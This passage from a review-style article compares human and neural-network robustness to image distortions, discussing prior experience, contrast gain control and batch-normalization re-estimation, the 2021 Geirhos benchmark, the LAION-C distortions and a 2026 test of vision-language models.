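| High-pass filtering | Large | Small (wrong) | Small (wrong) | Large (correct) |
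| Phase noise | Small | None (roughly correct) | No clear prediction | Small (correct) |

All three explanations account for the results with white noise, so the most studied distortion is the least useful for choosing between them. The training results are further evidence against texture as a complete explanation, because training on repainted pictures made networks worse under low-pass filtering, where relying less on texture should have helped. People were also far ahead of networks on pictures rotated by 90 degrees. This is a problem for all three explanations, because the rotation changes neither a picture's textures nor the strength of its coarse and fine patterns.

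## Do people do better because of what they have seen, or because they adapt?

People may do better than networks because they see objects through rain, fog and dirty glass all their lives, while standard networks train only on clean photographs. They may also do better because their visual system adjusts to what they are looking at, while a network's settings normally stay fixed after training. Neither explanation depends on whether people use shape, texture or particular frequencies.

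### What counts as having seen a distortion before?

Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2018 that experience can't fully explain why people do better. Their example was a carnival parade, where people who have never been in a shower of confetti still recognize what is behind it. They accepted that evolution and everyday life expose people to some distortions, but not to many of the exact ones in their experiments.

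The weak point of this argument is the word "exact", because experience with a similar distortion might be enough. Mintun and colleagues found that a few training examples close to the test distortion can help networks a lot, so even rare experience could be useful. But the 2018 networks trained on uniform noise still performed at chance on salt-and-pepper noise. If people needed as close a match as these networks did, seeing rain all their lives would not prepare them for either kind of noise. If a looser match is enough, people must be generalizing from rain to pixel noise, and that ability would need explaining.

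The table compares the 2018 results with everyday experience. The choice of counterparts is a rough judgment, not a measurement.

| Distortion | Closest everyday experience | Human advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced contrast | Fog and haze | Small |
| Low-pass filtering | Objects out of focus | Large |
| Uniform noise | Grainy photographs, television static | Large |
| Rotation | Looking at things while lying down | Large |
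| Eidolons | Rippled water, textured glass, peripheral vision | Large |
| High-pass filtering | Line drawings, perhaps | Large |
| Phase noise | None obvious | Small |
| Power equalisation | None obvious | Small |

The last two rows fit the experience explanation, since people had little advantage on distortions with no everyday counterpart. The first row, low contrast, doesn't fit, although standard networks also coped fairly well with it, which left less room for an advantage. The counterparts for eidolons and high-pass filtering are debatable. With enough imagination, one can find a counterpart for almost any distortion, so we can't tell from existing data how much prior exposure matters.

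### Training people on noisy pictures

If experience makes people robust, adults should improve with more of it. In *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, Jang and Tong (2025) trained 20 people on 800 greyscale photographs in Gaussian noise, over four sessions of about an hour each. The photographs showed eight kinds of animal and eight kinds of inanimate object. As in the 2021 study by Jang and colleagues, each photograph gradually emerged from the noise until the observer pressed a key and named it. Observers got feedback after every trial and a bonus for fast, correct answers.

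Over the four sessions, observers responded at higher and higher noise levels, while their accuracy stayed at about 90%. Before and after training, they took a test with new photographs, each shown for 200 ms. The test varied the noise from trial to trial to find the level at which they were right 57% of the time. They tolerated more noise after training, so they had not just memorized the training pictures.

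In a second experiment, 32 other people trained on 400 pictures over three sessions. Half saw only animals and half only inanimate objects, but the tests included both.

| Training | Test on animals | Test on inanimate objects |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | All 16 people improved | No significant change |
| Inanimate objects | No significant change | 13 of 16 people improved |

The noise was the same for both groups of categories, so people apparently learned what particular objects look like in noise rather than how to see through noise in general. Familiarity with the test can't explain the improvement, because it would have helped with both groups. The evidence that learning was specific is strong for people trained on animals (p = 0.0001) but weaker for those trained on inanimate objects (p = 0.099).

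Guessing could also have contributed, because people who have spent three sessions naming animals may guess "animal" more often when unsure. That would raise their score on animals and could hide a general improvement on inanimate objects. Jang and Tong prevented this in their networks by considering only the eight relevant categories when measuring thresholds, but they describe no such correction for people.

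### Can networks reproduce this learning?

Jang and Tong trained six networks, from AlexNet to Inception v3, on the same noisy pictures. Standard networks improved greatly on the categories they trained on and moderately on the others. To reproduce the human pattern, Jang and Tong first trained the networks on all 16 categories in mild noise, until the networks did about as well as untrained people. Training with stronger noise on one group of categories then improved performance only on that group.

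When only the first four layers of VGG-19 could change, training on one group of categories helped with both that group and the untrained one. The benefit was almost exclusive to the trained group when only layers 13 to 19 could change. From this, Jang and Tong infer that people's early visual stages had already learned to handle noise before the experiment, which left only later, category-specific stages to improve.

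The data don't fully support that inference. The networks' preparatory training used a weaker version of the test noise, while people's everyday experience is with rain, snow and dust. The model assumes that this experience prepares people equally well for pixel noise. If people's visual stages were robust from birth, that would also leave little room for general improvement. Children have had less practice than adults, but Jang and Tong point out that even young children have already taken in massive amounts of visual information.

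The study also doesn't show whether people's learning carries over to other distortions, because it tested people only with Gaussian noise. The trained networks improved on impulse, shot and speckle noise, pixelation and JPEG compression, but only slightly on blur and not on most other corruptions in ImageNet-C.

Practice affects comparisons between people and networks. In a 2021 study, a noise-trained VGG-19 did better than all 20 people tested, none of whom had received similar training. In a 2025 study, six noise-trained networks tolerated more noise than people did before training, but the difference was no longer significant after the people had trained on the same 800 pictures.

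People might even have learned during the 2018 tests. In the uniform-noise experiment, each observer completed 256 practice trials and 1,280 main trials, while Jang and Tong found improvement after 400 trials. According to the 2017 account, a beep signalled wrong answers during practice and the screen highlighted the correct category, but the main trials had no such feedback. The accuracy curves average over the whole session, so they don't show how well people did on their first noisy pictures. Researchers could use the public trial data to check whether accuracy improved from the first block to the last.

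### How gain control works

Adaptation could help people with a distortion they have never seen, without any learning. The best-understood example is contrast gain control, in which the visual system scales a cell's response by the activity around it. A simplified formula is

response = cell's input / (k + average input to neighbouring cells),

where k is a small constant. Suppose that k is 1, the cell's input is 10 and its neighbours' average is 20. The response is 10/21, or 0.48. Halving the picture's contrast halves both inputs, so the response becomes 5/11, or 0.45. It falls by about 5%, where a cell without gain control would lose 50%. At a tenth of the original contrast, the response is 1/3, or 0.33, because k now matters more. Later stages of vision therefore receive similar signals over a wide range of contrasts.

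Gain control is less useful against noise, because noise also increases the activity of neighbouring cells. Dividing by that activity weakens the response to the object as well as to the noise. Gain control also can't explain people's advantage on rotated pictures, since rotation doesn't change contrast.

People may have other built-in mechanisms that help. In 2017, Geirhos and colleagues suggested that people see noise as a layer in front of the object, while networks treat it as part of the object's texture. Standard networks also lack feedback from later to earlier stages. According to studies cited by Jang and Tong, such feedback markedly improves recognition of degraded images.

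### The corresponding step in a network

Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2018 to investigate whether normalization in the brain is connected to how well networks generalize. Many networks, including ResNet-50, already have a related step called batch normalization. It works separately on each feature, meaning each pattern that the network looks for across the picture:

1. During training, the network processes a batch of pictures and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the feature's activity.
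2. It replaces each activity z with (z − μ)/σ, so that the values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learned scale and shift follow, which the example below leaves out.
3. It stores running averages of the mean and variance over the training pictures.
4. After training, it uses these stored values for every new picture.

Gain control scales responses using the activity produced by the current scene, while a standard network scales them using values stored from clean photographs. Distortion can change both the mean and the spread of a feature's activity, and the stored values then no longer match that activity.

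In a made-up example, a feature's activity has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean pictures. Noise doubles every activity and adds 1, which changes the mean to 5 and the standard deviation to 2.

| | Feature present | Feature absent |
|---|---|---|
| Activity on a clean picture | 4 | 1 |
| Normalized with the stored values | 2 | −1 |
| Activity on a noisy picture | 9 | 3 |
| Normalized with the stored values | 7 | 1 |
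| Normalized with re-estimated values | 2 | −1 |

If the next step sets negative values to zero, as is common, only the "present" signal gets through on clean pictures. On noisy pictures, using the stored mean and standard deviation lets both signals through, so later layers receive evidence for a feature that isn't there. Re-estimating the mean and standard deviation on noisy pictures fixes this completely.

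But re-estimation works perfectly here only because the noise changed every activity in the same way. If noise turned the activities 4 and 1 into 6 and 5, with the same new mean and standard deviation, the re-estimated values would be 0.5 and 0. The two cases would be only half a unit apart, compared with three on clean pictures, because re-estimation can't restore a distinction that the noise has nearly erased.

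### How much accuracy returns?

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020), Schneider, Rusak and colleagues re-estimated these values on ImageNet-C, separately for each corruption and severity, without using labels or changing the network's weights. The table shows the results for a standard ResNet-50, which names 76.1% of clean pictures correctly. The last two columns are calculated from its error rates.

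| Corruptions | Stored values | Re-estimated values | Share of the loss recovered | Points still lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 26.7% | 41.6% | 30% | 34.5 |
| Blur | 35.1% | 44.3% | 22% | 31.8 |
| Weather | 46.1% | 56.2% | 33% | 19.9 |
| Digital changes | 45.6% | 58.5% | 42% | 17.6 |
| All fifteen | 39.2% | 50.7% | 31% | 25.4 |

Re-estimation therefore recovered a little under a third of the lost accuracy. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, obtained a similar improvement, from 39.2% to 48.7%, and reported that a few pictures, such as 32, are enough. Neither result shows how much of people's advantage comes from adaptation, because both studies tested only networks, on ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

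The improvement does show that the distorted pictures still contained useful features and that the network could detect them. Schneider and colleagues found no such improvement on a collection of unmodified photographs chosen because networks fail on them. They suggest that, for these photographs, the network had learned the wrong features.

Unsuitable stored values can also ruin performance on clean pictures. After its values were re-estimated on noisy pictures, the same ResNet-50 misclassified 93.6% of clean photographs. Stored values from noisy, low-contrast training pictures may therefore help explain why the 2018 noise specialists failed on undistorted greyscale pictures, though Geirhos and colleagues didn't test this.

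However, batch normalization can't be the main cause of poor robustness, because the original VGG-16 doesn't use it and still lost about half its accuracy under mild noise in the 2017 experiment.

### Adapting to a single picture

In most of these tests, the network had many pictures with the same distortion to adapt to. People can often recognize an object in the first distorted picture they see, so adaptation to a single picture is a closer comparison. Schneider and colleagues tried this by combining the new values with the stored ones:

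μ = (N·μ_stored + n·μ_new) / (N + n).

Here n is the number of new pictures, and N is the number of pictures the stored values count as. The variance σ² follows the same rule. With N = 16 and a single new picture, the error score relative to AlexNet's fell from 76.7 to 71.4, compared with 62.2 after full re-estimation. With N = 1, the score rose to 117.8, because an estimate from one picture is too rough to be weighted equally with one from the whole training set.

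No single mean and spread suits noise, fog and blur at once, so re-estimating them from batches of pictures barely helped when the batches mixed all corruptions and severities at random. The error rate fell from 61.1% to 60.9%.

Group normalization avoids this problem by calculating the mean and spread within each picture, in both training and testing, which makes it more like gain control. On the mixed pictures, a ResNet-50 trained with group normalization had an error rate of 57.3%, about 4 percentage points lower than with batch normalization. That improvement is small compared with the accuracy lost to distortion, so normalizing each picture separately evidently doesn't make a network robust by itself.

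### Experience and adaptation together

Schneider and colleagues also re-estimated the values of networks that had trained on altered pictures. The table gives accuracy on all fifteen corruptions.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Stored values | Re-estimated values | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs only | 39.2% | 50.7% | 11.5 |
| Repainted photographs | 45.2% | 53.1% | 7.9 |
| Adversarial noise | 50.4% | 58.0% | 7.6 |
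| AugMix | 48.3% | 59.8% | 11.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 58.1% | 64.5% | 6.4 |

Training on adversarial noise improved performance by about 11 points, and so did re-estimating the values of a standard network. Doing both added 18.8 points, about 4 less than the sum of the separate gains. Networks can therefore benefit from both experience and adaptation, and there is no reason to expect people to be different.

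Some of the benefit of training on distortions may come from better stored values. Schneider and colleagues found that different kinds of noise require similar means and spreads, and they suggest that this is why training on Gaussian noise helps with other kinds.

More experience can also make adaptation unnecessary. Re-estimation lowered the error score of a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7. It made almost no difference when the same design was first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures (51.7 before, 51.6 after), and it raised the score of a larger network with the same training from 45.7 to 47.3.

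### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To separate experience from adaptation, researchers would need to measure how well people do on their first picture with an unfamiliar distortion. They could design several new distortions, have other people rate how familiar each one looks, and first show each observer only one picture per distortion. This would take many observers, since each would give only one answer per distortion. Some observers would then see a long run of pictures with one distortion, without feedback, while others saw all the distortions in random order. Everyone would be tested again the next day.

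| Explanation | First picture | Long run of one distortion | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier experience | Good only if the distortion resembles a familiar one | Little change | Little change |
| Immediate gain control | Good even if the distortion is unfamiliar, provided it mainly changes contrast | Little change | Little change |
| Slower adaptation | Poor | Rapid improvement | Improvement gone |
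| New learning | Poor | Gradual improvement | Improvement remains |

The random-order group would show whether improvement depends on seeing the same distortion repeatedly, as it did when Schneider and colleagues re-estimated values from batches. Testing both trained and untrained categories would help distinguish the last two rows. Adaptation to the distortion should help with all categories, while the kind of learning Jang and Tong found should help mainly with the trained ones.

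Researchers can control a network's experience more easily than a person's. They could train a network on images with ordinary bad visibility (rain, fog, dim light and poor focus), leave out everything resembling the laboratory distortions, and test it with both its stored values and re-estimated ones. Everyday experience would be enough to explain people's advantage if the network matched them with its stored values, but adaptation would be needed too if it matched them only with re-estimated values.

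## Do networks trained on very large image collections still fail on new distortions?

Networks trained on pictures from the internet learn from far more images than those trained only on ImageNet. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues compared several of them with people and found that the best had closed most of the gap between networks and people measured in 2018. But the internet contains many noisy and blurred pictures, so these networks may already have been trained on the distortions in the test. Li and colleagues built LAION-C in 2025 to address this problem.

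### The 2021 benchmark

The 2021 benchmark consists of 17 sets of pictures and 85,120 answers from 90 people. Twelve sets contain the distortions from 2018. The other five change how the object is depicted, using sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, photographs repainted in the style of paintings, and cue-conflict pictures. Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 networks, including the ones below. Accuracy and error consistency with people are averages over all 17 sets.

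| Network | Training pictures | Accuracy | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50 (BiT-M) | 14 million | 65.4% | 0.240 |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| Large vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

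CLIP came close to the human average, the large vision transformer exceeded it, and Noisy Student exceeded it by a wide margin, at least when people viewed each image for 200 ms.

Among the three ResNet-50s, more training pictures seemed to help, but with diminishing returns. Going from 1.3 million to 14 million pictures added 9.5 percentage points, and going to 940 million added only 2.3 more. The training methods also differed, so these gains aren't due to the number of pictures alone. In a regression across all 52 networks, those trained on more than ImageNet were significantly more accurate. Transformers had no significant overall advantage over convolutional networks, though the effect of more data depended on the design.

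A network can also become more robust without a larger collection. SimCLR crops, recolours and blurs ImageNet photographs and learns from the altered copies. Its widest version scored 67.7%, the same as the ResNet-50 trained on 940 million pictures. Networks of the same width generalized just as well when trained with labels on the same kinds of altered pictures, so the gain came from the alterations. Width also contributed, since the ordinary-width SimCLR scored only 59.6%.

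Geirhos and colleagues also tried to find out why CLIP did so well. They used CLIP to relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but this didn't make the network more robust. A version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 did poorly on nearly every test except high-pass filtering, so CLIP's training method wasn't enough by itself either.

### Where people were still ahead

People were still more accurate than the networks on five of the 17 sets: sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict pictures and low-pass filtering. Low-pass filtering was the only one of the twelve distortions from 2018 on which people were still more accurate. Networks had overtaken people on uniform noise, rotation and all three eidolon distortions, where the gaps had once been large. Xu and colleagues later reanalyzed the same human data and also found that people often did better than networks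 under strong blur.

Each of the five sets removes the object's fine surface detail or makes it misleading, which fits the idea that networks depend on such detail more than people do. However, networks did better than people on the repainted photographs, whose texture is also misleading.

On these five sets, a network's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its error consistency with people. On the other twelve, more accurate networks didn't make more human-like errors. Part of this pattern could arise without any change in how networks recognize objects, because a difference in accuracy between a network and people limits their error consistency. The limit rises as less accurate networks catch up with people, and falls as networks that are already more accurate than people improve further.

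Noisy Student had the highest accuracy of the 52 networks, but its errors were less consistent with people's than those of a standard ResNet-50. Wichmann and Geirhos say that predicting errors on individual pictures is a much stricter requirement than matching average accuracy.

A network's errors seem to depend more on its training pictures than on its design. On the five sets that change how objects are depicted, a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 trained on the same photographs had an average error consistency of 0.66 with each other. Two ResNet-50s, one trained on ordinary photographs and the other on repainted ones, averaged 0.31. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that different networks learn the same shortcuts from the same pictures.

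### Had the networks seen the distortions before?

Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million pictures and captions from the web, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms. They easily found similar pictures for all four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital changes). A network trained on such pictures might therefore score well on ImageNet-C because it has learned to handle these particular distortions, even if it can't handle new ones.

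Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2021. They thought CLIP had probably trained on more greyscale and low-contrast pictures than standard networks, but not on many eidolon or cue-conflict pictures.

Familiarity doesn't fully explain the 2021 results. Networks overtook people on eidolons, which must be rare on the web. People also kept their lead under low-pass filtering even though blurred pictures are common on the web, but this is weaker evidence because web pictures may seldom be as blurred as the test pictures. To separate familiarity from generalization more cleanly, researchers needed distortions that web collections were unlikely to contain.

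### Six artificial distortions

LAION-C applies six distortions to photographs from ImageNet's validation set, each at five levels.

| Distortion | Change to the picture | Mildest to strongest level |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Other photographs of similar average colour replace its tiles | Tile sizes from 4 to 28 |
| Glitched | Rectangular areas slide sideways and the colour channels separate | 4 to 20 areas |
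| Vertical Lines | Short coloured line segments replace the picture | 224 to 60 columns |
| Geometric Shapes | Squares, circles, stars and other shapes cover it | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Patches of other photographs, 16 by 16 pixels each, cover it | 100 to 1,200 patches |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Cells of a 14 by 14 grid become lighter or darker | Brightness changes from 50 to as much as 255 |

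Only some of the test's 16 categories are the same as in the Tübingen protocol. The new ones include butterfly, fruit, snake and musical instrument. Li and colleagues removed photographs that showed objects from two categories at once, which left 273 per category and 131,040 distorted pictures in all.

Nineteen people gave 11,400 answers in the laboratory, and 58 vision models classified the pictures. The table compares people with a standard ResNet-50 and the two most accurate networks, the large vision transformers EVA and EVA-02. Each figure is the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five levels.

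| | Average person | Best person | EVA | EVA-02 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 28.0 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 18.8 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 78.2 | 20.8 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 93.6 | 23.4 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 76.4 | 21.2 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 40.6 | 7.0 |
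| Average | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 66.8 | 19.9 |

EVA's overall lead comes almost entirely from three distortions. On Luminance Checkerboard, Geometric Shapes and Stickers, it was 38 points more accurate than the average person. On the other three, it was less than 3 points ahead of the average person and 6 points behind the best people. EVA-02 did better than EVA on those three and roughly matched the best people. At the strongest level of Vertical Lines, the best person outperformed every network.

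The 55.2% for the best person is the average of the highest scores on each distortion, so it combines results from different people. Each observer saw only two distortions, and about six people saw each one. Picking the best of six favours people who happened to guess well, which makes the figure a demanding standard for networks to beat. Time pressure is also unlikely to explain the networks' lead, because people saw each image for 2.5 seconds without a mask.

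Most networks didn't reach this standard. Li and colleagues list scores by distortion for 16 networks. Only four exceeded 55.2%, and seven exceeded the human average of 47.0%. The six trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs scored between 19.2% and 33.2%, far below the human average.

The researchers also tested two general-purpose AI models from 2024 that accept pictures and text. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.2%, both above the average person's score. When GPT-4o made mistakes on Stickers, it typically named something in one of the patches instead of the object behind them.

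The averages by distortion are safer to use than the separate figures for each level, because the two conflict for Geometric Shapes and Stickers. For one large network, the figures for the levels of Geometric Shapes average 12.3%, but two other tables give an average of 64.4%. For Stickers, the levels average 45.4%, but the same two tables give 24.6%. The figures for the other four distortions agree.

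### How new are these distortions?

Li and colleagues offer statistical evidence that LAION-C differs more from web pictures than ImageNet-C does. They used a CLIP network to convert pictures into features and then calculated the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of the features in two collections. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. But a stronger version of a familiar distortion could also increase this distance, so a larger distance doesn't prove that a distortion is new.

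Networks also score much lower on LAION-C than on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C. This is weaker evidence, because the method used to set LAION-C's distortion levels partly built low scores into the test.

A fine-tuning experiment, designed to check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information, also provides indirect evidence about novelty. The researchers took a very large vision transformer pretrained on 2 billion LAION pictures and fine-tuned it on more than 336,000 ImageNet pictures with the six distortions.

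| Distortion | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 35.4 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 42.4 |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 27.0 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 9.6 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 25.4 |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 42.8 |

Fine-tuning added 42 points on Vertical Lines, which suggests that the network hadn't already learned to handle this distortion from web pictures. The gain was much smaller for Luminance Checkerboard, because the network already did well on it. The network may have generalized to this distortion, or its training may have included something similar, such as scenes with patches of sun and shade.

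The results also show that even the best networks generalize imperfectly. Without fine-tuning, EVA was 40 points below the fine-tuned network on Vertical Lines and 32 points below it on Mosaic. People also scored well below the fine-tuned network, but they had no comparable training. Li and colleagues think the fine-tuned network probably relied on features that people don't use.

### Training that hides parts of the picture

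A distortion can be absent from a collection of pictures and still resemble something that happens during training. EVA and EVA-02 first trained by masked image modelling, which means predicting hidden parts of a picture from the visible ones. This is practice for recognizing objects behind stickers and shapes, and Li and colleagues suggest it as a possible reason why networks do so well on these distortions. They can't detect this kind of familiarity by comparing collections of pictures.

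The scores for Stickers support this explanation. Of the 16 networks, only the four trained by masked image modelling (EVA, EVA-02 and two BEiT-v2 networks) were more accurate than the average person. The five trained by CLIP's method, on 400 million or 2 billion pictures, scored between 19.2% and 24.6%, compared with 29.1% for the average person. EVA and EVA-02 used only 30 million and 38 million pictures for their masked training, so the largest collections didn't produce the best results here.

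The Geometric Shapes results don't fit this explanation as well. The larger BEiT-v2 scored 43.8% on Stickers but only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes, about half the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50. This might mean a network can handle one kind of covering and fail badly on another. But the figures for Geometric Shapes are inconsistent, so the test is worth repeating before drawing that conclusion.

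Networks can do well on Luminance Checkerboard without masked training. The highest score, 98.6%, came from a vision transformer trained with CLIP's method. Li and colleagues chose this distortion to test adaptation to local lighting, which they describe as essential to human vision, yet people did far worse on it than the best networks. Li and colleagues suggest that transformers benefit from processing light and dark patches separately. Networks may also benefit from having exact pixel values in cells that look almost black or white to people.

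### Do networks recognize the object or the background?

In LAION-C, a network can get the right answer without recognizing the object. A picture that shows mostly water, for example, is more likely to contain a boat than a chair. Li and colleagues suspect that networks use such clues when stickers hide most of the object. They estimate that the stickers cover 66% of the object at the mildest level and 92% at the strongest.

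But the stickers also cover the background. If the pictures are 224 pixels wide, 1,200 randomly placed stickers would cover about 99.8% of each picture. Background clues could therefore help at weaker distortion levels but hardly at the strongest. The researchers didn't directly test whether background clues help, for instance by removing the object and checking whether networks could still name it.

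People can also use the background, so using it isn't an unfair advantage in naming the category. But if EVA's lead on Stickers comes from the background, it shows that EVA makes better use of the remaining clues, not necessarily that it is better at recognizing partly hidden objects.

### Different mistakes

The published plot shows error consistency between networks and people on LAION-C ranging from about 0.15 to 0.45, but the main text gives a range of 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues conclude that networks have become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

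That may be right, but these numbers are hard to interpret, because LAION-C has no figure for agreement between people to compare them with, and the score is limited when people and a network differ in accuracy. On Luminance Checkerboard, the average person was right 53.1% of the time and EVA 97.2%, so their error consistency cannot exceed about 0.06, even if they recognize objects in the same way.

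Combining distortion levels can have the opposite effect and make two observers seem more alike than they are. Suppose each observer is right on 90% of mildly distorted pictures and 10% of strongly distorted ones, but their errors within each level are unrelated. At either level, they agree on 82% of the pictures. With equal numbers of mildly and strongly distorted pictures, each observer's overall accuracy is 50%, so the expected agreement is 50% and error consistency is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. This value arises entirely because both observers find strong distortions harder.

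Li and colleagues say they compared each network with the full list of human answers, which suggests that they combined the levels. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues calculated error consistency separately for each level and then averaged the results. Because the methods seem to differ, the similar ranges in the two studies don't show that networks' errors have stayed equally far from people's.

### Tests in 2026

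Researchers still use both sets of pictures. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses the 2021 benchmark to measure how well networks generalize. *Back to Source* (2026) uses the LAION-C distortions to test methods that adapt a network while it is being used. Neither paper uses the pictures to make a new comparison between people and networks on unfamiliar distortions.

Newer models that combine vision and language still have trouble with some fairly ordinary distortions. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested models from four families (Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma) on 49 types of change to a picture. Mild glass blur, which slightly displaces nearby pixels, lowered accuracy on a set of visual questions by about 8 percentage points on average. Elastic stretching and changes in resolution caused the largest losses, up to 34 points.

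How severe a distortion looked did not reliably predict how much it harmed these models. Mild spatial changes often did more damage than far more visible changes to brightness or colour. Saxena and colleagues compared the models only with their own accuracy on undistorted pictures, so the results don't show whether people would have lost less accuracy. Glass blur and elastic stretching are both in ImageNet-C, which suggests that distortions researchers have studied for years can still reduce accuracy.
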